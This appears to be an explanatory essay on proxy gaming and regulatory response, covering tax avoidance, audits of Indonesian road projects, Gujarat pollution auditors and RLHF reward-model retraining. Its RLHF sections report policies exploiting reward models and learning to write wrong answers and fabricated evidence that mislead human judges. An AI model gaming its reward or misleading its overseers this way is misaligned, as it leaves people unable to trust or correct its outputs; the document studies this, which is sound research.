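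Suppose a school sets its pass mark at the previous year's average score. Pupils would average 30 without a pass mark, and drilling adds half a point for each point on the pass mark. A pass mark of 44 produces an average of 52, which becomes the next pass mark, followed by 56, 58 and 59. The distance from the stable value of 60 falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. But if pupils added 1.2 points for each point on the pass mark, the pass mark would rise from 44 to about 83 and then to 129. Retraining, here the yearly reset of the pass mark, would then drive the escalation instead of stopping it. In general, the bound guarantees convergence below it but doesn't prove that every case above it diverges.

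A stable point need not be a good one. At a pass mark of 60, the school's prediction matches the average, so the school has no error to correct, even though half of the average score comes from drilling. Stability means only that the model is the best one for the data it produces. A different model might produce better data, which is why Frankel and Kartik's regulator does better to commit to a lower weight than to keep re-estimating. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions about the loss, stable points lie close to the best possible model when sensitivity is low.

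If agents respond fully between rounds, retraining more often gets the regulator through the rounds sooner but doesn't change the ratio. The school would reach 60 sooner in the first case, and its pass mark would climb faster in the second. A regulator in the second case needs a measure that is harder to inflate, or lower stakes, before faster retraining will help.

### Does the faster side gain?

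Agents do not always respond fully before the regulator next updates its rule. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when both sides learn at different speeds. It treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. Earlier work usually assumed that the regulator leads by publishing a rule and that agents respond at once.

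They show that relative speed determines who leads. If the regulator updates rarely, it in effect commits to each rule long enough for agents to settle on their best response. It can then learn how they respond and choose its rule accordingly. If the regulator updates much faster than the agents, it adjusts to their latest behaviour before they change it again. The agents can then learn how the regulator responds, so they effectively lead.

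Whether a regulator does better by committing or by adapting depends on the game. In Frankel and Kartik's model, it does worse by updating quickly. When gaming at full weight would vary as much as quality does, a regulator that commits to the best weight has a squared error of 0.29. If it keeps re-estimating the weight while many separate agents respond, it ends up with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. Each agent is too small to affect the weight, so none has a reason to limit its gaming.

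Now suppose the agents act as a group and have learned that the regulator reduces the weight when they game more. Assume also that an agent's reward is the weight times its score, with no deduction for average gaming. The group does best by cutting its gaming to about 49 percent of the full-weight level, because the regulator then raises the weight to about 0.8. Both sides benefit from the regulator's speed, since the regulator's error falls to 0.19 and the agents' net gain from gaming is more than 50 percent higher than when the regulator leads.

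Zrnic and colleagues likewise found standard learning problems in which both sides prefer the agents to lead. They also show that a regulator can bring about either order by choosing how often it updates. Before investing in faster responses, a regulator should therefore consider whether agents can anticipate its responses. A trade association might be able to restrain its members' gaming, but thousands of unconnected loan applicants could not coordinate to restrain their own.

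### Early warning of tax avoidance

British tax law offers a test of whether a regulator can win by adapting faster. Under the Finance Act 2004, promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes had to disclose them to the tax authority, generally within five working days of offering them to clients. The authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), issued a reference number that clients had to put on their tax returns. Officials no longer had to wait for those returns to learn that a scheme existed, so the government could change the law while promoters were still selling the scheme.

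The disclosure rules helped but did not end the race. The National Audit Office found in *Tax avoidance* (2012) that disclosures had enabled HMRC to get some loopholes closed. Yet promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2013 that promoters signed up as many clients as they could before the law changed, then moved on to another scheme. Some promoters did not disclose their schemes, and defended themselves against penalties with a barrister's opinion that they didn't have to.

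Early disclosure speeds up only discovery, the first step of the response. In the opening example, if a regulator discovers a trick after one month instead of twelve but takes another eight months to close the loophole, the trick still returns 90. It took 60 units of effort to develop, so it remains worth developing. Officials also have to pursue clients who have already used a scheme, and the backlog suggests that this was slow.

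The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of the rules' success. A fall could mean that promoters have stopped creating schemes, or that they have stopped disclosing them. A steady flow of new schemes shows that the race continues, but it doesn't show how much more tax clients would have avoided without the rules.

### What makes a regulator adapt?

A regulator that can respond quickly may still have little reason to. John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator itself limits how far a proxy can diverge from the goal. Natural selection does this in animals, because a female deceived by a low-quality male tends to leave fewer descendants. The market does it among firms, since a firm whose internal measures reward the wrong things will earn less and may go bankrupt.

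John and colleagues trace how this pressure might work through a company. Top managers want profit and judge the sales department by its revenue. The department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Staff can raise that number by keeping calls short, even when a longer call would have produced a sale. If revenue falls, the head of sales has a reason to change the measure. If the department hides the problem with an accounting trick, profits still suffer, and top managers have a reason to intervene. They call this a proxy cascade because the constraint at the top limits gaming at every level below.

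The argument explains why firms don't all end up like the Soviet nail factory, but the market can be slow to correct gaming. John and colleagues acknowledge that gaming may be visible inside companies because the market hasn't yet had time to correct it. If staff find a new trick every year and a badly run firm takes ten years to fail, the firm could suffer from ten tricks before the market removes it. Managers who notice falling profits can act sooner, but only if they can tell that the measure is to blame. Economists have often taken the survival of a business practice as evidence that it works well, but that evidence is weak when selection takes this long.

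The market also protects only the goal it rewards. A company can profit while its emissions harm people who are not its customers. Competition then keeps its internal measures tied to profit, not to public welfare. A ministry faces even less of this pressure, because it doesn't go bankrupt when its targets stop measuring what citizens want. Voters and auditors can apply some pressure, although voters also have to judge the ministry by proxies.

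Natural selection can also act too late. John and colleagues cite a suggestion that females of some bird species have favoured ornaments so burdensome that the ornaments may raise the species' risk of extinction. Extinction would end the arms race without making the proxy reliable again.

In a commentary published with the article, the theorist Jonathan Bartlett adds that selection can reward good proxies and eliminate bad ones, but cannot create better ones. Female lampreys could use PZS because larvae already released it in quantity and males did not. A firm or ministry can design a new measure, which may be quicker than waiting for a useful variant to appear, but someone still has to think of it.

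Deliberately revising the rules sometimes works over long periods. John and colleagues cite twentieth-century drug regulation. Drug companies repeatedly found ways around the rules and regulators repeatedly changed them, yet medicines became much safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. Other causes, including better science, must have contributed, so the history doesn't isolate the effect of faster regulation. It does show that progress toward a goal is possible while agents keep finding ways around the rules and regulators keep revising them.

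Agents may have a lasting advantage in speed when the regulator depends on their expertise. Another commentary on the article gives the hypothetical example of a company's board chair trying to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance or fraud. The chair has to persuade the directors one by one, while the chief executive can work out which of them matter most, contact them first and turn them against the chair. The board hired her partly for her quick thinking and talent for persuasion, so it can't remove her advantage by choosing slower executives without losing abilities it wants.

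The commentary suggests that a regulator in this position should recognize its disadvantage and hire sub-regulators. These specialists may keep up with the executive when the chair cannot. But they are also agents, and the chair needs some way to judge their work without having their expertise.

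## Can retraining the reward model keep up with the AI it trains?

An AI developer controls both the policy and the reward model, so it can stop training the policy, update the reward model and then resume, whereas a tax authority cannot make promoters of tax schemes wait while it closes a loophole. This seems to give the developer a good chance of staying ahead, but whether it does depends on how many new judgements each update takes and whether the people making them can see what has gone wrong.

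### Why a reward model goes out of date

Developers usually train the first reward model on answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers unlike those, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to this shift. For example, if people preferred answers with two citations to answers with none, the reward model may add a point for every citation, and the policy may end up writing eight, some of them invented. The reward model's score for such an answer is an extrapolation, because nobody has judged an answer like it.

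*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model became less accurate when either the prompts or the answers differed from its training data, and that accuracy fell more when the answers differed. This is a problem for developers because reinforcement learning can use the same kinds of prompts throughout while the answers keep changing.

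Collecting more of the original data is not a full solution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may not arrive at the best policy even with unlimited training data. RLHF is the whole procedure of collecting human judgements, training a reward model on them and training a policy against that model.

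### The refresh loop

To correct the reward model, the developer can sample pairs of answers from the current policy, ask people which is better, retrain the reward model with these comparisons and resume training the policy. Raters who notice invented citations will prefer answers without them, and the retrained reward model will stop adding points for every citation. The policy may then drift towards some other feature that the reward model overrates, so the developer repeats the loop. This makes the process a proxy treadmill in which the regulator, here the developer, decides how often to update the proxy.

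Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such a loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People chose between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a reward predictor kept learning from their choices while the agent trained. To test whether the updates mattered, the researchers trained some predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These predictors did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same sequence in endless rallies. The comparisons in this test came from the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the result.

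Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to chat assistants. They had people compare answers from their best current policies, added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they sampled from several versions of the policy at once.

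The researchers also tested whether the new data helped only because there was more of it. One training run used about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset. Another used the same total, divided equally among the original data, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling and answers from refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so which answers people had judged mattered even when the amount of data was the same.

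However, each round of the loop is harder than the last. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched people's choices on 74 percent of comparisons from the original data, 70 percent of those from best-of-n sampling and 67 percent of those from refreshed policies. The decline is probably because better answers are harder to tell apart. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, since the model's training data had included all three kinds of comparison.

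*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, contains similar evidence. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as people 81 percent of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time when they had seen a negligible difference or were unsure. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. As a policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart, so a typical comparison provides less information and the developer needs more of them.

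Meta collected new comparisons every week and trained five successive versions of its chat model. The third was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Until then, each version had learned only from answers by the version before it. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem. The model had forgotten a skill rather than gamed the reward model, but the episode shows that a developer also has to decide how much earlier training data to keep in each round.

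### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these decisions systematically to find out whether the refresh loop solves over-optimization, postpones it or keeps producing it in different forms. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some experiments, 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a proxy on the results, then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

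The refreshes helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, with the policy restarted from its original state, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences.

The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, was less effective but still much better than a single round. Part of pooling's advantage is quantity, since by the fourth round the pooled data contained 4,000 comparisons and the alternatives had 1,000. But the fixed-size sample slightly outperformed the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that older comparisons are still useful. Pooling also takes more computation, because over four rounds the reward models train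 on 10,000 comparisons in total (1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000) instead of 4,000.

Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine their scores. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from different rounds was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

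The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable method. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy almost always gives the same kind of bad answer, even an accurate reward model has few good answers to reinforce. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly did not recover.

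Repairing the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair the policy. Restarting avoids the problem but discards anything useful the policy has learned. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) had already used the combination that Wolf and colleagues recommend. It ran three rounds, each time retraining on all past comparisons and restarting from the initial policy, and its method outperformed those that used a fixed dataset.

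In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, retraining the proxy limited over-optimization but didn't end it. The gains for most methods shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four with every method. In every round, the proxy's scores began to diverge from the gold scores again as the policy moved far from its starting point. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the policy had no way to fool the gold model, which made over-optimization easier to limit.

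### Looking for errors in advance

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before training exposes them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an automated attack that searches for answers a reward model overrates. It generates answers that one reward model scores above a reasonably good ordinary answer, but that two reward models score very differently. A large difference suggests that an answer is unlike the training data and probably bad. The researchers then label the ordinary answer as the better one, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

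That result shows only that the new reward model resists this attack. Because the attack relies on disagreement, it will tend to miss errors that both reward models share, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every member of their ensembles. The automatic labels can also be wrong, because an excellent but unusual answer might score highly and cause disagreement. The reward model would then learn to score it low.

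Developers can also make better use of the judgements they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* uses importance weighting, which counts old comparisons more heavily when they resemble the current policy's output. If the current policy is five times as likely as the old one to produce the answers in a comparison, that comparison counts five times as much when the reward model retrains. In the paper's experiments, this achieved a higher final reward than standard training without any new labels. The researchers retrained the reward model after 200,000 samples because retraining after every policy update would take too much computation.

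Importance weighting works less well as the policy moves further away. Suppose that out of 1,000 old comparisons, 10 now have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The usual formula for the effective number of comparisons is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which is about 39 in this case. The reward model has to rely mostly on a handful of judgements, and any mistakes among them count heavily.

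*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers throughout training, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test. Such methods can get more use out of old judgements, but they can't supply new ones. If no answer in the data has eight citations, developers can't learn what people think of one by weighting the data differently. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed dataset's coverage limits what a developer can learn from it, and that efficient learning requires collecting new data during training.

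### How often to refresh

If the developer refreshes the reward model every k steps, the policy has k steps in which to exploit each version. A simple model shows what a smaller k achieves. Suppose that right after a refresh, each training step adds 1 unit of true quality, but that this falls by 0.01 with every step as the policy moves away from the answers people have judged. After 100 steps, further training does harm. Over k steps, the policy gains

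k − k²/200

Now suppose the developer trains for 1,200 steps in total, each reward model needs 1,000 new labels, and each refresh fully restores accuracy:

| Steps per reward model | Reward models needed | New labels | Total gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 12 | 12,000 | 600 |
| 50 | 24 | 24,000 | 900 |
| 25 | 48 | 48,000 | 1,050 |

Halving k halves the quality lost to gaming but doubles the number of labels. Cutting k from 100 steps to 50 adds 25 units of quality per 1,000 extra labels, while cutting it from 50 to 25 adds only about 6.

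The best interval between refreshes depends on how much effort the labels take. In this example, if each new reward model uses resources worth F units of quality, the best interval k is √(200F) steps. When F is 12.5, that is 50 steps. When F is four times as large, at 50, the best interval is 100 steps, but the refreshes then use up everything the policy gains.

Real increases can be much larger. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 1,000 comparisons took about an hour. Judges in a later study of AI-written programs spent about nine minutes on each program, or 150 hours per 1,000. A developer can pool old labels, as Wolf and colleagues did, so that each refresh needs fewer new ones.

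The interval can also change during training. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons about half as often once training had run twice as long, so each doubling of the training time used about the same number of labels. This schedule collects labels most often early on, which suits a policy that changes quickly at first and more slowly later.

Refreshing the reward model more often doesn't always require more labels, since the developer can divide the same number among more rounds. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules. One collected all the comparisons before training a single reward model. Another retrained everything from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. They note that shortening the period between retrainings improves the results but requires more retraining. Their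 method avoids retraining from scratch by making a small update to both the reward model and the policy after every batch.

Asghari and colleagues' best version matched the results of the single reward model with fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for the single model. Frequent updating explains only part of this reduction, because their version also asked for judgements on the pairs of answers the reward model was most uncertain about. Earlier methods with continuous updates tended to collapse after a certain number of batches, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal. Without such adjustments, fast updates can be unstable, just as repeated refitting did not always stabilise in the previous section.

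### Mistakes that judges do not see

Retraining the reward model on new labels can correct only the errors that human judges notice, no matter how often the developer does it. If a policy learns to write wrong answers that look right, the judges will approve of them, and the next reward model will learn to reward them too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was whether the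 code passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 judges of the question task had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage. The 10 judges of the programs were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Training made people approve of the outputs more often, although correctness barely improved:

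| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained policy's code was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. On the question task, the trained policy's fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

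Wen and colleagues trained each policy once, so they did not directly test the effect of retraining the reward model and training the policy again. But if a developer retrained the reward model on these judges' labels, about 48 of every 100 wrong programs would have a favourable label, compared with about 30 before the policy was trained. Retraining twice as often would produce more labels with the same mistakes.

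A later attempt to replicate the study casts doubt on how the misleading answers arose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs made the training unrealistic. On the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that in roughly 87 percent of cases the policy could not have known the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right.

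When Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let the policy reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They then shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, and accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that did not happen this time. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the gaming, although they do explain why the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

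The replication covers only the question task with the general reward model and does not repeat the human study. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories also shorten their inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

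The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect. Still, a result from only 10 judges is not strong evidence. Both sides agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

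The dispute also suggests that giving judges more time and better access to the facts may raise the ceiling more than asking them for labels more often. When the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, answering correctly became an effective way to score highly.

### Labels from AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so a developer that uses them can refresh the reward model far more often. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the approach to 2022 work that had a language model choose between answers according to written principles. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which training on AI feedback gave results comparable to training on human feedback. An AI judge can also read a long passage in seconds, which removes one of the limits on Wen and colleagues' human judges.

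Cheaper labels help with a judge's random mistakes, but every new batch will repeat its consistent ones. A second AI judge may not catch these either. The nine AI judges in Kohli's panel often made the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

An AI judge that never changes also has the same problem as the frozen reward predictor. Even if the developer refreshes the reward model every hour, the policy can still move towards answers unlike any that the judge was trained on. Asghari and colleagues used a fixed judge in their experiment: their "raters" were a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The experiment shows that frequent labels from such a judge can train a policy efficiently. But the same judge also measured the policy's success, so the experiment could not show whether the policy had learned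 to exploit the judge.

*Cross-Model Entropy* replaces judgements entirely with a reward calculated from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token. This removes the labelling bottleneck, but a false statement that many people repeat can also be highly probable.

Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing answers will eventually become too hard for people to do alone, and suggest having an AI help them. For example, the AI could explain why one answer is better, and a person could check the explanation. This would let people judge harder answers only if the explanation is easier to check than the answer. If the AI claims that a program fails on a particular input, a person can easily test the claim by running the program on that input. But a plausible summary of the evidence may be no easier to check than the original answer, and fabricated evidence helped mislead Wen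 and colleagues' judges.

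## When do audits keep a measure tied to its goal?

A regulator that can't check the goal directly in every case may still be able to audit a sample. A tax office, for example, accepts most returns as filed but goes through a small number line by line. John and colleagues argue that a proxy drifts away from its goal when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure on it. Audits can counter that pressure because an agent who games the proxy risks losing something if audited.

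### The deterrence condition

Suppose gaming is worth g to an agent, the regulator audits each agent with probability p, and an audit always exposes gaming. If an exposed agent loses F, the expected loss from gaming is p times F. Gaming is therefore not worthwhile when

p × F > g

With an audit rate of 5 percent, the penalty F must exceed 20 times the gain g. F includes everything the agent loses, so if the regulator only takes back the gain, F equals g and the expected penalty never exceeds the gain at any audit rate. The required penalty is smaller for risk-averse agents and larger for risk-seeking ones.

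Real audits miss things, and auditors cannot always prove what they suspect. If d is the chance that an audit of a guilty agent leads to the penalty, the condition becomes

p × d × F > g

The smallest penalty that deters gaming, as a multiple of g, is then:

| Audit rate | Every audit leads to a penalty | Half do | One in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 10 |

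Even a certain audit may therefore fail to deter gaming if penalties are light or auditors find little they can prove.

Wrongly punishing honest agents also weakens deterrence, because being honest then offers less protection. If an honest agent who is audited has a chance q of being penalized, the condition is

p × (d − q) × F > g

If the audit rate is 5 percent, an audit catches gaming with probability d = 0.5, and it wrongly flags an honest agent with probability q = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 50g to deter gaming, where g is the gain from gaming. Without false positives, it would only have to exceed 40g. At a penalty of 50g, an honest agent would expect to lose a quarter of g from being wrongly penalized.

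Agents also choose how much to game. If small and large offences carry the same penalty, an agent who games a little may as well game a lot. To discourage that, each extra unit of gaming has to add more than one unit of expected loss.

### Village roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when an audit goes from unlikely to certain. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant. The projects had an average budget of about $8,900 and normally a 4 percent chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. After winning their funding but before starting to build, 283 of the villages learned that they would be audited for certain. Olken assigned the audits at random to whole subdistricts, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to one another and might expect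 an audit too.

To measure theft, he compared what each village claimed to have spent with an independent estimate of what the road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off the truck even without any theft, so the team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost. The villages did not hear about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, so they could not prepare for it.

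In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7 percent of spending on the main items in the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the analysis compares only villages in the same district with similar experience of the programme, the difference shrinks to 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small structures, the reduction was about 9 points and statistically significant in both analyses. The audits probably reduced theft, but their effect on the roads alone is uncertain.

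The villages had claimed nearly all the missing money for materials and labour they did not use. The prices in their accounts matched local prices even where an audit was unlikely. It is easy to find out what a truckload of gravel costs, but much harder to tell how much gravel is in a finished road. The officials seem to have gamed the part of the accounts that was hardest to check.

The threat of an audit appears to have mattered more than what the auditors did when they came. In each subdistrict where audits were certain, auditors visited one randomly chosen village during construction and all the villages after it was finished. Olken found no significant difference in missing spending between villages that had the early visit and those that did not.

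Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when every village expected an audit, probably because most of the problems the auditors found were breaches of procedure, which don't prove theft. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages. Half the villages had not kept their daily expenditure ledger properly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17 percent had too few receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement, for example, is suspicious but doesn't show that anyone stole them.

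Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less spending missing, according to Olken's separate survey, so the auditors were finding at least some real problems. But evidence good enough to rank villages may not be good enough to convict an official, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main threat was embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. A village head could also lose the next election. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose heads faced an election within two years, which fits the idea that audits work better when exposure has serious consequences.

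According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a research centre's summary of the experiment, many people considered the audit agency corrupt. Its audits still reduced theft, so an auditor can be useful even when people suspect it of corruption.

Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468. But auditing every village may not have been the best value. The cost rises roughly in line with the number of audits, while auditing only 25 or 50 percent of villages might achieve most of the deterrence. Olken raises this possibility but could not test it, because his experiment compared only the usual audit rate with a rate of 100 percent.

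### Can villagers do the auditing?

Villagers use the road, so they have a reason to want it built properly, and they can watch the work for free. In other randomly chosen villages, Olken's team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for their spending. In some of these villages, it also handed out anonymous comment forms and had someone read a summary of the answers at the meetings.

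The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent but hardly changed total missing spending. They reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points and had no effect on missing materials. A common way to steal wages was to persuade people to work for nothing and then bill the project for their labour. A worker who exposed this might get the money, whereas one who exposed missing gravel would share the benefit with the whole village and might make an enemy of the village head.

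The comment forms reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 points, but only when schools sent them home with pupils. When neighbourhood heads gave out the forms, missing spending did not fall. The comments from those villages were also more favourable, although more money was missing there. Olken infers that the heads gave the forms to people who were likely to praise the project. Officials who have a say in who does the auditing can thus weaken an audit without interfering with any auditor.

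Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, build on Olken's experiment and report a larger effect of the villagers' own monitoring where there was no government audit, but no effect where there was one. They argue that people may put less effort into monitoring a project when they believe a competent authority is already monitoring it. If so, a regulator can't assume that the effect of a second audit will add to that of the first.

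### Auditors hired by the firms they audit

Many auditors depend on income from the firms they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who checked their pollution. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor. The auditor is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

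Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared auditors' readings with independent measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the independent measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

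The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the independent teams found. A wish to flatter clients would not explain this by itself, because very low readings would have made the factories look cleaner. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an unremarkable pass attracts less attention, and that writing one down is cheaper than taking a proper sample, even at a clean factory.

The way factories bought audits explains much of this. A factory could look for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Once the two had agreed on the result, the auditor also had no reason to spend money on measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. An honest auditor charging the average price would have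 lost about 16,000 rupees on each textile factory.

The system did have safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of any auditor who filed false reports. But hardly anyone repeated the measurements, so an auditor who lied was unlikely to be caught. Under the deterrence condition, even a very large penalty (F) is ineffective when the probability of being caught (p) is close to zero.

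### Checking the auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives. For two years, they randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system in which the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

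The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, which suggests that the system changed how auditors behaved rather than merely attracting more honest ones. Some reports were still inaccurate. Under the new system, 39 percent of particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the rechecks.

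Rechecking a fifth of the readings can be enough because a persistent liar takes the risk many times. An audit team may inspect up to 15 factories a year. If each factory has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance that none of a team's false readings is rechecked is about 3.5 percent if it lies about all 15 factories and 80 percent if it lies about one. Rechecks are therefore better at exposing auditors who routinely invent readings than those who occasionally do a client a favour.

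The experiment tested the changes only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors who receive higher pay can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Rechecks are weaker if factories still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors continue to win business. And assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. Some evidence supports the accuracy bonus in particular, since reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped when the bonus began, but this evidence comes from a comparison over time, not from randomly assigning the bonus.

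More accurate reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories outside the new system. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think those readings are genuine, because the factories had poor records and other samples from them were also far above average.

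Most of the improvement was at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent when pollution was above ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, while one far above it could greatly reduce its risk by cleaning up. Better information about small violations doesn't change much if the regulator won't punish them.

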